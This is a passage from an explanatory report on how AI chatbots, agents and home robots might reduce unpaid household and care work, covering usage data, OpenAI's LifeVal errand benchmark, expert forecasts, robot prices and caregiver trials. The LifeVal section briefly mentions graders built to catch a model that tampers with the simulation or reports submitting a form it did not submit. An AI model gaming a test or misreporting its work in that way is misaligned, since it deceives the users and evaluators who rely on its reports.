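Half an hour a week is worth about $84 billion at their own wage, $100 billion at a little over $14 an hour, and more than $130 billion at the $19 an hour implied by GAO's estimates of home production. Each amount is at most a few percent of GAO's total for the nation's unpaid work.

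The researchers regard their range of 0.5 to 5 percent as conservative because it is far below the time savings of 43 to 64 percent that they derive from the browsing study's gains of 76 to 176 percent. Describing those gains as time savings is closer to what the study measured than the original wording. But the study covers only productive websites, and most housework doesn't happen on a website. Halving the time spent on household management and shopping would save the average American about 98 minutes a week. If a third of adults saved that much, the average saving would be about half an hour a week. That is plausible in 2026, but so is five minutes.

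The valuation also can't be used to estimate changes in labor supply, because it counts an hour of saved housework as worth $12.02 whether the person spends it on a second job or on a nap. The researchers note that, unless men use AI more, women would gain more from an equal percentage saving because they do more of this work.

### ChatGPT and Copilot

Work makes up a somewhat larger share of ChatGPT use than of Gemini use. About 69 percent of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, according to OpenAI data cited by Iscenko and colleagues, compared with 86 percent of conversations in Google's data. The difference is partly because OpenAI counts messages, so an afternoon spent revising a report adds dozens to its total, while Google counts whole conversations. Google's data also include AI Mode, which people use for quick questions they would once have typed into a search engine.

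Both companies leave out most accounts that employers provide, so the true share of home use is smaller than their data show. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October with messages up to September 2026, covers only the plans that individuals usually manage themselves and excludes the company's coding product. OpenAI says the data therefore probably understate business and technical use.

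OpenAI's data are most useful for the distinction between asking and doing. A message counts as asking when the user wants information or advice, and as doing when the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. In *From asking to doing*, OpenAI reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, and that asking is still the largest category outside work. This fits Google's finding that people use AI to plan household tasks. An answer may shorten a chore, but the person still has to do it. ChatGPT takes over more of the work when it writes a letter to the landlord.

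People use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The increase in kinds of task is less impressive, because the count includes every kind a person has ever tried and so can never fall. OpenAI also reports that people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide. This could bring AI to more household tasks, though the company doesn't say how many of those people's messages concern the home.

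The clearest estimate of the share of AI use that goes to household production comes from a Microsoft study, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter 2026), which sampled 686,722 Bing Copilot conversations from 54,841 users in 2024. It defines household production by the third-party criterion and includes cooking, cleaning, child care, repairs, personal finance and event planning. Household production and personal care together were the main use for fewer than 10 percent of users. Schoolwork was the most common main use in two-thirds of countries. The sample has up to 250 users from each country, so Luxembourg counts as much as the United States, and household use was more common in richer countries. It includes only people with at least five conversations.

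*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, classified 20.8 percent as work and 19.6 percent as coursework. The remaining 60 percent is personal, a category as broad as the one in the American polls. The division between work and other uses has barely changed since mid-2024 in three of the four countries. If people were steadily using ChatGPT for more of their household tasks, the personal share might have grown, though work use could have grown just as fast.

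Sorting conversations by purpose is also less exact than these percentages suggest. In a validation test by Daepp and Slaughter, two human reviewers labeled the same conversations and agreed on only 69.8 percent of them. The language model's labels matched those of one reviewer slightly more often than the two reviewers' labels matched each other. A recipe request could come from someone doing housework, enjoying a hobby or cooking in a restaurant, and the conversation may not show which.

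### What a log can reveal about time saved

To calculate how much time AI saved someone on a task, a researcher needs to know how long the task took with AI, how long it would have taken without it, and whether the result was as good. A company's log contains only part of the first, because it records the time spent in the chat but not the time spent checking the answer, finding the documents or standing in line at the office. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a finished conversation doesn't show that the user reached her goal or saved any time.

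Logs also can't separate tasks that AI shortened from tasks that people took on because of AI. Suppose two men have identical logs, each showing 20 minutes spent asking a chatbot about a parking fine. One would otherwise have spent two hours on the city's website, so he saves 100 minutes. The other would have just paid the fine, so he does 20 extra minutes of unpaid work. The twentyfold figure for government services could therefore come from people who finish their paperwork sooner, or from people who now contest, claim and apply for things they used to leave alone. People in the second group have less free time, though they may be better off.

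The browsing panel avoids some of these problems because it follows the same computer before and after its users start using ChatGPT. But it records households rather than individuals. If a mother finishes the insurance forms faster and her son plays more games on the same computer, the household appears to have exchanged chores for leisure, even though the two changes are unrelated. Logs from a personal account avoid that mistake but contain nothing about the person's life outside the chat.

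Neither kind of record includes anyone's working hours. To find out whether AI at home leads to more paid work, researchers would have to link people's AI use to records of their jobs, as Halldén and Stenberg linked Swedish tax deductions for cleaning to earnings. The best test would be a lottery, like the one for water taps in Tangier, that gives some households an AI product and has everyone keep a time diary before and after. Assistants are now hard to test this way, because about half of American adults already use them and most of the rest say they don't want to. Agents that pay bills and file forms would be easier to test while few households have one.

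## Tests and forecasts of which household tasks AI can take over

Chat records show what people already ask AI to do, but people often take years to use everything a new product can do. Researchers test the software directly by giving it a household task and checking the result. Scores on tasks done on a screen rose quickly during 2026. For cooking, cleaning and laundry, the best evidence comes from an expert forecast and from the robots that companies have begun to sell.

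### OpenAI's test of personal errands

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 169 tasks that OpenAI built to find out whether its models can finish people's errands for them. The published examples include finding a kindergarten after a move, planning meals for a parent with diabetes and organizing volunteers for flood protection, according to *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

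Each task comes from someone who has done it several times in their own life and has lived with the results for more than a year. That person writes the request and supplies what the model needs to know, such as medical results, last semester's course schedule and their own past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The model works in simulated websites and accounts, including an inbox that may already contain an email with test results, and can search a stored copy of the web.

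The task writer also lists what a good result must contain, with points for each item. A second AI model, GPT-5.6, awards the points. It has a record of what changed in the simulated accounts, so a model gets no credit for a form it reported submitting but didn't submit. Another automatic grader gives a score of zero if the model tampered with the simulation to get its result.

To check the grading, 17 people scored 30 of GPT-5.5's attempts. They gave an average of 83.6 percent, compared with 84.2 percent from the automatic grader, and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.86. The averages are therefore trustworthy, although the people and the grader sometimes disagreed about individual tasks. People checked only GPT-5.5's attempts, so GPT-5.6 may still be more lenient when it grades its own work.

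OpenAI published the scores in interactive charts. 박정환 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, extracted the underlying data:

| Model | Release | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

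Most of the improvement came in the first three months. The last gain is too small to mean much on a test of 169 tasks, and at their highest settings GPT-5.6 scored 82.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra 82.5 percent.

### From a score to time saved

An average of 80.6 percent could mean that the model did every task about 80 percent right, or that it did most of them perfectly and failed the rest. If one task in five fails completely and obviously, a busy parent can do that one herself, but if every application has a few mistakes, she has to check them all line by line.

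Suppose a kindergarten search takes a parent two hours. With an agent, she spends 10 minutes explaining what she wants and 20 minutes checking the result, saving 90 minutes if the result is good. If one search in five is useless, she loses the half hour she spent on that one, so the average saving is 66 minutes. For a grocery order that takes 20 minutes, with five minutes of explaining and five of checking, the same failure rate leaves an average saving of six minutes. These made-up numbers illustrate why agents will probably save much more time on long, rare tasks than on short daily ones.

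The time an agent takes matters less, as long as nobody has to watch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model needed about 40 minutes per task on a general test of computer use, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also demonstrated the model searching for a pediatrician and an apartment and dealing with a motor vehicle office appointment.

The price of computing also limits which errands are worth handing over. According to 박정환's figures, one attempt at the highest setting cost an estimated $9.65 with GPT-5.6 and $20.04 with GPT-6 Astra, at the rates OpenAI charges developers. If an hour of housework is worth $19, the rate GAO's estimates imply, an attempt has to save about half an hour with GPT-5.6 to be worthwhile, and a little over an hour with GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers don't pay per task, but the company still has to cover the cost.

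Real errands are harder than the test in some ways. A simulated website doesn't put anyone on hold or send a security code to a phone, and reviewers threw out tasks that the model couldn't have completed with the information it had. OpenAI also used LifeVal for a year to decide what to improve, so its models may do better on these tasks than on unfamiliar ones. On the other hand, reviewers required the tasks to be fairly difficult, and an ordinary online order is probably easier than the average task in the test. Yang and colleagues compare OpenAI's models only with one another, so the scores don't show how the software compares with a person doing the same tasks.

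### Facts the model fails to find

The kinds of failure changed over the year. GPT-5.2 sometimes reached its text limit before answering, but no later model did. GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it couldn't find or verify something, which Yang and colleagues link to the model's greater caution. A person can take over when the model reports that it couldn't find something, but may not notice a wrong date on a benefits form until the office rejects it.

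Wrong information or bad recommendations were the most persistent failure across all the models. Often the model had missed a fact that the user had mentioned in an earlier conversation. Yang and colleagues looked at the items on the grading lists that depended on personal information and sorted them by where the model could find it:

| Where the fact was | Share of items the model got right |
|---|---|
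| In notes supplied with the task | 55.8% |
| In the short memories ChatGPT keeps about a user | 47.8% |
| In past conversations | 33.3% |

When the researchers moved facts from the notes into past conversations, the model's accuracy on those items fell from 55.8 to 41.5 percent. Even the 33.3 percent figure overstates its ability to find facts in past conversations. For every item of this kind that the model always got right, the researchers concluded that it could have found the fact elsewhere or guessed it from a conversation's title. The model mostly searched old conversations by keyword, so a search for "allergy" would fail if the user had written "she can't have nuts."

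Knowledge of this kind makes up much of the mental load of running a household. A mother choosing a summer camp knows that her son gets carsick and that his grandmother visits in July. If she has to write all this down before an agent can choose a camp, the agent takes over the search, but she still has to do the remembering. Better retrieval of these facts would help a lot, and companies are likely to work on it, since the facts are often already in the user's account.

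### What Americans say they would pay

OpenAI had to decide which tasks to include. Time use surveys list what people do but don't show where they would want help, so Yang and colleagues asked 3,837 Americans about a "perfect digital superassistant" that would give perfect advice and carry out digital tasks without mistakes but couldn't do physical work. Each person saw up to 30 activities and stated the most they would have paid for the assistant's help with each one throughout 2025. The researchers averaged the answers for each activity and scaled them up to the whole country, which gave a total of $1.7 trillion a year across 148 activities.

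| Activity group | Examples | Per person a year | US total, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services | Managing money, arranging repairs | $1,812 | $505 |
| Caring for and helping others | Home schooling, looking after an adult | $1,289 | $329 |
| Personal care | Buying or selling a home, health services, banking | $856 | $239 |
| Education | Homework, taking a class | $654 | $190 |
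| Volunteering | Teaching, phone calls | $386 | $100 |
| Consumer purchases | Groceries, comparing prices | $267 | $81 |
| All other activities | Hobbies, job search, government paperwork | $1,097 | $302 |
| **Total** | | **$6,360** | **$1,746** |

The total is about 30 percent of GAO's estimate of the value of all the nation's home production, and about 17 times the $100 billion that Google's researchers got by assuming a saving of 30 minutes a week. It far overstates what a real product is worth.

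Nobody in the survey had to pay, and people tend to name higher prices when they aren't spending their own money. Respondents also had to imagine a product that never makes a mistake. Much of the appeal of such a product is that its owner could forget about the task, but the owner of a real assistant that gets about 80 percent of the points still has to explain the task and check the work.

Adding up the answers exaggerates the total further. Respondents valued help with the average activity at about $43 a year. A person might pay that for any one activity but wouldn't necessarily pay $6,360 for all 148, because after the first few payments she would have less money left and fewer problems to solve. The activities also overlap, so someone who values help with both grocery shopping and comparing prices may be counting the same errand twice.

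The average can also be high when few people want the product. Yang and colleagues lowered answers above the 95th percentile to that level, but this has little effect if a sizable minority names a high price. If 90 people out of 100 would pay nothing for help and ten would pay $500, the average is still $50. The sample was also less representative than it looks, because the researchers kept only the 1,826 people who answered five screening questions correctly, fewer than half of those who took part. People who read a question about AI carefully may well be keener on AI than others.

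The survey probably understates the benefit to people with little money. A cleaner with three children and no savings may say she would pay nothing to avoid a task that takes up her only free evening. The survey would then record no value, although an hour saved could matter more to her than to a lawyer who offers $300.

### Why the money isn't a measure of hours

Yang and colleagues didn't rank the activities by time, because some short tasks have large consequences. Choosing health insurance may take an evening a year, but a bad choice can cost thousands of dollars. People who would pay for help with it mostly want a better decision, and they would pay nearly as much if the assistant saved them no time.

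Americans spend about 18 minutes a day, or 110 hours a year, buying goods, but respondents said they would pay only $267 for help with all consumer purchases, which is about $2.40 an hour. This may be because many people enjoy shopping or because the assistant could take over only part of it. Respondents also offered more for help with volunteering than with shopping, although people shop far more often than they volunteer.

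At $19 an hour, an assistant valued only for the time it saved would have to save 55 minutes a day to be worth $6,360 a year. Paperwork, planning and shopping for goods together take the average American only about 28 minutes a day, so much of the $6,360 must reflect other things, such as better results, less worry and exaggeration.

The same problem affects the test scores, because OpenAI chose the tasks largely by how much people said they would pay. A model that scored 100 percent on LifeVal would handle the errands people value most, but those errands might take up very little of their time. Most of the hours go to physical chores, which the survey deliberately left out.

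### A forecast from before ChatGPT

Between September 2020 and June 2021, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan what percentage of the time people currently spend on each of 17 household tasks could be automated in five and in ten years (*The future(s) of unpaid work*, 2023). The researchers let the experts count any use of AI and asked them to consider only what would be technically possible.

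The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Fifty-seven of the 65 experts changed at least one estimate. The spread narrowed only a little, as the average standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell from 28 points to 24.

On average, the experts thought that 27 percent of the time spent on a task could be automated within five years and 39 percent within ten. The ten-year figure was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care. It was highest for grocery shopping, at 59 percent, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21 percent.

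The 39 percent figure gives every task equal weight, so a rare chore counts as much as daily cooking. Care makes up about a fifth of Americans' unpaid time in the ATUS, and weighting housework and care by their share of that time gives about 41 percent, or 80 minutes of the average day. Individual experts' estimates of how much of the time could be automated in ten years ranged from 9 to 72 percent.

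Some of the disagreement was related to the experts' country and gender. British experts' ten-year forecasts averaged 42 percent and Japanese experts' averaged 36 percent. In Britain men were more optimistic than women, and in Japan women were more optimistic than men. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many Japanese men in senior jobs have little experience of housework, since working-age men in Japan do only 18 percent as much of it as women do. Some of these men wrote that high prices would keep demand low, but one Japanese woman pointed out that people already buy expensive rice cookers. The 65 experts were split between two countries, so each of these groups is small, and the explanations are guesses.

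Corporate researchers and people in start-ups, who build the machines, gave the lowest forecast of any professional group, at 35 percent. Academics forecast 40 percent and people on the business side 42 percent.

### How the forecast has held up

The forecast's five years ended between September 2025 and June 2026. The experts made it before ChatGPT came out, and they probably didn't expect software to be filling in benefit applications by 2026. But they identified shopping and dealing with services as two of the most promising areas, and both involve a lot of the kind of searching and form-filling that LifeVal tests.

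Software alone can't reach the 27 percent forecast. An agent that did all of the average American's paperwork, planning and shopping for goods without help would take over 28 of about 199 minutes of unpaid work a day, or 14 percent. Even that is generous, since the 28 minutes include walking around stores. Families could already avoid the trip in 2020 by ordering groceries online, but a person still picks the items off the shelf and delivers them. The other half of the forecast would have to come from machines that cook, clean, do laundry or look after people.

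The experts had also named cleaning as a promising area. When they answered, household cleaning robots were the most widely sold robots in the world, and the robot vacuum was already becoming a common appliance. Since then, no machine has taken over cooking, and laundry robots are still at an early stage. The five-year forecast was therefore probably too high for physical chores, though nobody can settle this exactly, because "could be automated" refers to what is technically possible, not what people have bought.

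The ten-year forecast runs to 2030 or 2031. It could still prove right, but only if robots improve over the next few years about as quickly as digital agents did in 2026. Many of the experts had trouble leaving social considerations out of their answers, especially about childcare, where most of their objections concerned whether people would accept a machine.

### Home robots in late 2026

Households can order robots that do more than vacuum. One is NEO, a soft-covered robot with two legs and human-like hands, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026) reported in July, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and that buyers put down a $200 deposit. The first American homes were due to get one in late 2026.

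Reports from October differ on whether NEO ships to US homes yet. Hale (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026*, writes that it does, while Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still describes it as available for pre-order. Either way, few families can have lived with one for long.

NEO does not yet do chores reliably on its own. Mielnik reported that operators would control it at first. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described a robot controlled by a person in a virtual reality headset. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their grip, but that the robot needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

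The American company Weave Robotics has chosen an easier problem. Its Isaac 1 robot moves on wheels, has no fingers and does three jobs: folding laundry, making beds and tidying rooms (Popa, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, 2026). The company began taking preorders in July, at $7,999 or $449 a month, with deliveries due in the fall (PYMNTS, *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026).

Isaac 1 can fold shirts and shorts unaided, according to IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in New Atlas. For trousers and other complicated tasks, a remote operator controls the arms, using the robot's cameras to see. The robot runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge. This doesn't show how fast it folds, but a slow robot would still be useful if it worked while the family was out.

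The table shows how much work each robot would have to take over to be worth its price, if an hour of housework is worth $19. For buyers, it assumes the robot lasts five years without repairs.

| | Isaac 1 | NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $7,999 | $20,000 |
| Monthly price | $449 | $499 |
| Hours a week it must save if rented | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Hours a week it must save if bought | 1.6 | 4.0 |

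An average man and woman together spend 7.8 hours a week on cleaning, laundry and similar chores. An Isaac 1 would have to do 70 percent of that to be worth renting, which seems unlikely because it can't fold trousers by itself. Buying one looks more reasonable, at least for a large family with many shirts to fold, because it would have to save only 1.6 hours a week. But it saves time only on folding and tidying, since washing machines and dryers already do the harder parts of laundry.

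Remote operators also change how home robots affect the supply of labor. When an operator folds a family's trousers through a robot, the chore moves from unpaid work to market work, much as it does when the family hires a cleaner. The operator can live far away, but the family has to accept a stranger seeing inside their home through a camera. Operators' wages also limit how low the price can go. If an operator earned $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would cover at most 33 hours of work, or just under eight a week, before the cost of the robot.

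Robots are having trouble even in workplaces, where tasks are more uniform than in a home. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025, but only a few thousand were working and most of the rest were bought for entertainment. In November, Agility Robotics became the first company devoted to humanoid robots to list its shares in the United States. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots.

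## Care work and the planning of family life

Care fills about a fifth of Americans' unpaid time, and it can determine whether a person is able to take a job at all. A robot can fold laundry at any hour, even while the family is out, but a toddler or a grandfather with dementia who has started to wander at night can't wait for care. People have barely used AI for care so far, and it makes up a smaller share of Gemini conversations than of people's time. The British and Japanese experts thought machines could take over only 21 percent of physical childcare within ten years.

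### Why care is hard to speed up

A washing machine saves time because the family wants clean shirts and doesn't mind how long they took to wash. In much of care, the time itself is the product. Someone who watches a three-year-old from one o'clock to four has to be there for three hours, however good her tools are. Nor can she do it in advance, as she could cook Thursday's dinner on Tuesday night. In the formula for chores, her productivity never rises, so her hours stay the same whatever the elasticity.

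Presence also matters to the person receiving care. A boy with a fever wants his father to sit with him, even if an app gives perfect medical advice.

A carer can hand supervision over to someone else or combine it with another task, as most parents already do when they keep an eye on children while cooking or cleaning. If a machine did the cooking, these parents would still have to stay in the house. They could use the time saved for paid work only if they could do that work at home, as a translator can but a nurse can't.

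Sensors and cameras let caregivers be on call instead of watching. With a fall alarm, a daughter can do something else while her mother naps, but she can't go far, because somebody has to come when it goes off. In Caregiver Action Network's *Caregiver Tech Insights Survey* (2026), one respondent's greatest stress was "Working outside the home and not knowing how my husband is doing." A good monitor might help this person keep a job, but the statistics would not show this effect directly, because the person's employment status would not change.

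### Childcare grew while housework shrank

Parents cut back on cleaning but spent more time on childcare. *The Rug Rat Race*, by the economists Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey (2010), uses American time-diary surveys going back to 1965. Until the early 1990s, mothers spent about 12 hours a week on childcare. By 2007, mothers with a college degree spent about 21 hours and other mothers about 16. Fathers' hours rose too.

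The increase among graduates is a puzzle for Becker's theory, because their wages had grown most and each hour at home meant giving up more pay. Ramey and Ramey think the cause was competition for places at selective colleges, which led parents to spend more time on lessons, sports and other activities that might help an application. They point to Canada, where admission is less competitive and graduate mothers' childcare time didn't rise in the same way. The explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since ideas about good parenting changed in the same years. Part of the increase may also come from a change in surveys, because the ATUS replaced smaller university surveys in 2003.

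The WIRED article *Momfluencers Are Pitching AI as a Better ‘Coparent’ Than Men* cites a 2022 government survey in which employed mothers averaged 12.5 hours of childcare a week, 40 percent (about three and a half hours) more than in 1975. Women's housework fell by about six hours a week between 1975 and 1995, so childcare may have taken up a good part of the time no longer spent on housework, although the two figures cover different groups of women.

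If Ramey and Ramey are right, parents do some childcare to help their children compete for college places, and no amount of it is ever enough. A chatbot that tutors every applicant gives none of them an advantage over the others. A mother who no longer has to explain fractions may spend the hour driving her daughter to a debating club, which would leave her no more time for paid work.

### Who does the planning

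Time diaries record the drive to the debating club but mostly miss the thinking that led to it. The sociologist Allison Daminger studied this work in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), interviewing both partners in 35 couples, most of them well educated. She divided it into four steps: anticipating a need, finding options, deciding, and monitoring the result. For example, a mother notices a week before the school trip that her son's shoes are tight, compares a few pairs, agrees on one with her husband, spends four minutes ordering it, and remembers on Thursday that the parcel hasn't come.

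Daminger found that women did more of this work overall, but their share varied by step. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Is AI the Answer to Moms’ Mental Overload?*, men and women tend to share the research and the decisions, while women do more of the noticing and monitoring. AI assistants are best at comparing options, so they help most with the part that couples already share. To notice the shoes, software would have to know about the boy's feet and the trip. In OpenAI's test of personal errands, the model got only a third of the items right when they depended on facts from past conversations.

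A study of 35 couples can show what mental load consists of, but it is too small to show how common it is. *Beyond Time* (Barigozzi, Biroli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 415 couples with children under 11 in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. Both partners answered questions about who organizes the household and then kept diaries for one weekday and one weekend day. Sixty-three percent of the women said they were the main organizer, but 52 percent of the men said their partner was. So in at least 11 percent of couples, the woman said she was the main organizer and the man disagreed.

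Women also reported more fatigue from feeling responsible for the family, especially if they had a college degree. Among people with jobs, women were more likely than men to say they often thought about family arrangements while at work. If AI lifted some of that load, they might do better work in the same hours, a gain that measures of labor supply would miss.

The survey measures how people see their own situation, so its results can't be converted into hours. A woman was more likely to be the main organizer when she did a larger share of the tasks than her partner, and this mattered more than how many hours she spent on them. Since organizing and doing tasks seem to go together in a family, an AI agent that took over some of her errands could also relieve her of planning the ones it could handle from start to finish. The data come from a single period, so they can't show whether doing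 more of the tasks leads to organizing them or the reverse.

### Will software take over the planning?

Management researchers Altman and Humberd (2023) argue in *The Gendered Division of Household Labor and Emerging Technologies*, a Brookings Institution working paper, that AI may relieve people of managing a household, which no appliance has done. A robot vacuum shortens a chore, but somebody still has to remember to run it. Online stores already suggest when to reorder, and health portals remind patients when a vaccine is due. In their account, software could also book the appointment, compare summer camps, and check that an elderly relative has taken her pills. The paper also includes driverless cars, because so much of a family's planning concerns who will drive whom.

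They also argue that a tool can help someone who doesn't use it. A colleague's husband was at home on a rainy day with their nine-year-old son and asked ChatGPT what to do, and it suggested baking cookies. When an ingredient was missing and the cookies stayed raw, he asked ChatGPT again instead of calling his wife, who finished her working day without interruption.

Altman and Humberd offer examples but no data, and some of the examples show drawbacks as well as benefits. One woman checks on a new dog walker through a camera that records short videos. She gains peace of mind but spends part of her working day watching videos of her dog. In the cookie example, AI saved one phone call, and, as they acknowledge, the father could have used a search engine. A mother whose husband and children call her ten times a day would gain more. Their argument also went beyond what products could do in 2023,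 when chatbots could only answer questions. Agents that book and buy things have since strengthened the part about planning.

The sociologist Marianne Cooper (2026) takes the opposite view in *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?*, a TIME article, arguing that new technology rarely changes existing beliefs about who should do what. She relies on Cowan's history of appliances and on research into newer tools. Across 29 countries, women often take the lead in their family's online communication. Mothers also oversee their children's use of screens, a job that didn't exist two generations ago. Because phones make them reachable at any hour, they feel "never off the clock." Expectations of mothers also keep rising.

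Cooper compares this with an estimate by the consulting firm PwC that AI support for unpaid household work could be worth $330 billion if 40 percent of people adopt it. That is more than three times the estimate by Google's researchers, partly because PwC also counts lower stress and greater well-being as gains.

Cooper's history is partly right. Full-time housewives' hours didn't fall, but by Ramey's estimates the average woman's unpaid hours did, so on the whole innovation didn't add to women's work. Cooper's point about responsibility holds up better. Someone has to instruct a family agent and check what it did, and monitoring is one of the two steps that women already do more of. If the agent sends every question to the mother's phone, she still does the managing and has to supervise the agent too.

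How an AI agent affects the division of family work may depend a good deal on which parent's account it uses. An agent that reminded the father about a child's vaccine could move some of the load to him. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025), a report on companies that market such assistants to overwhelmed mothers, raises the opposite possibility, that they "let male partners off the hook." The mother would then be less tired, but the division of work would stay as unequal as before, and the father would have the free time.

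### Trials and surveys of parents and carers

The best trials so far measured children's development and carers' mood. They left out the time that carers spent.

The largest trial took place in the Andes of northern Peru. Fink, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru*, enrolled 2,461 mothers of babies and randomly assigned their communities to a parenting chatbot, health worker visits every two weeks, or neither. The chatbot sent weekly suggestions for activities, which software picked from material written by experts. At about two and a half years old, children in the chatbot group scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a development test than children who got neither, and children in the home-visit group scored 0.17 higher. The chatbot cost $41 per child and the visits $654.

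Mothers' mental health didn't improve in the trial by Fink and colleagues. The trial didn't measure mothers' time, but a service that suggests games to play with a baby probably doesn't save them any. The trial is good evidence that cheap software can improve care, which helps the child a lot but doesn't increase labor supply. About one in seven mothers in the chatbot group couldn't connect at first, and these mothers were poorer and less educated than the others.

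*A Parallel-Group Randomised Waitlist-Controlled Trial* (Cheng, 2026) tested a website with lessons, exercises and an AI chatbot for relatives of people with dementia. The 274 participants lived in 43 countries, gave at least ten hours of care a week and had some symptoms of depression. Half got access at once and the rest a month later. After that month, the first group scored 1.8 points lower on a 27-point depression scale and felt slightly less burdened. The gap mostly closed once the second group got access, which makes a real effect more likely. Participants found the chatbot the most helpful part, but the trial tested the whole package, so the lessons may account for much of the benefit. The outcomes didn't include hours of care or paid work.

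*NegotiAge* (Ramirez‐Zohfeld, Murawski and colleagues, 2026) gave 125 dementia carers up to 45 minutes of training, practicing family arguments with AI characters, such as persuading a parent to accept help with cleaning. A month later, their score on a standard questionnaire about the burden of caring had fallen by 3.2 points. But every group in the trial got some training, so without an untreated group for comparison, it is unclear whether the training caused the fall.

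Lin, Gao and Dong (2026), in *Large language model–assisted support among caregivers of patients with epilepsy*, included a comparison group. They followed 296 people at a Chinese hospital who cared for a relative with epilepsy for an average of 7.25 hours a day. Among those who used the chatbot DeepSeek for advice, the burden score fell by 8.2 points over three months. Among those who didn't, it fell by 5.9 points, 3.9 of them in the first month. Carers evidently feel better over time without any software, perhaps because they join a study when things are at their worst. A fall of 3.2 points in a study with no comparison group is therefore weak evidence that the software helped.

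DeepSeek users still improved by 2.2 points more, on a scale that runs to 88. However, they had chosen to use it, and heavier users did no better than lighter users. Much of the other research is even smaller. *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025) interviewed 16 relatives who tried a chatbot, and the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* mentions an app for which the evidence of an effect on depression comes from about a dozen people.

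Estimates of how many carers use AI depend on whom a survey reaches. NORC's *Caregiving in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that 7 percent of 321 unpaid carers, from a panel that represents US households, used AI agents such as ChatGPT in December 2025, and another 10 percent were planning or considering it. Caregiver Action Network, a charity, surveyed 272 people on its email list, and 59 percent had at least tried AI for caring. Subscribers who answer a survey about technology are probably keener on it than most carers, so NORC's figure is closer to the truth for December 2025.

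The charity's survey is more useful on paperwork. Thirty-seven percent of respondents said they spent 11 hours or more a week on coordination, such as making appointments, renewing prescriptions and dealing with insurers. The average American spends a little over an hour a week on household management. An AI agent that halved this time would save the average person about 35 minutes a week and one of these carers at least five and a half hours, enough to matter to someone deciding whether to keep a job. People overstate their housework when they answer from memory, so the true figure for carers may be much lower. Even if it were half as high, family carers would gain far more from such software than almost anyone else.

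Few carers use AI that way yet. Their most common reason for turning to it was to understand a diagnosis, followed by preparing questions for the doctor. Parents interviewed for *Is it a Reliable Guide* (2026) similarly asked AI mostly about a sick child, often before they called a professional. Such answers can calm a worried parent but seldom reduce the next day's work. The software carers already have isn't always a relief either. More than 350 carers surveyed by OATS from AARP (2026), a charity that teaches older people to use technology, rated patient portals both the most useful tool and one of the most frustrating.

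### Men, women and AI

Women do most of the care and the planning, so they stand to gain most from software that helps with either, provided they use it. In the United States nearly as many women as men now do. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), from its February survey of 5,119 adults, shows that the remaining difference is in how often and how confidently they use it:

| Share of US adults | Men | Women |
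|---|---|---|
| Had ever used a chatbot, 2024 | 39% | 28% |
| Use chatbots, 2026 | 50% | 47% |
| Use them daily, 2026 | 27% | 20% |
| Are very or extremely confident using them, 2026 | 22% | 15% |
| Say chatbots help their productivity, 2026 | 35% | 25% |

Women do 46 percent more unpaid work than men, but fewer of them use chatbots every day. If each daily user saved the same percentage of their unpaid work and nobody else saved anything, women as a group would save only about 8 percent more time than men.

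Other countries have wider gaps. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports on a Harvard Business School paper that combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries. In studies that cover both sexes, 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women used generative AI. The gap had narrowed over the years but had stayed at around 16 percent since early 2025. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, found that women under 35 were 5 percentage points less likely than men of their age to use the technology. The gap was 17 points among people 65 and over, an age at which many women look after a husband.

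The gender gap, however, seems to have closed for ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. According to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025), OpenAI estimated that as many as 80 percent of ChatGPT's first users were men, and that by June 2025 people with typically female names used it slightly more. OpenAI guesses sex from first names and has data only on its own product. Pew also found no gap for ChatGPT, but it found higher use among men for Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude.

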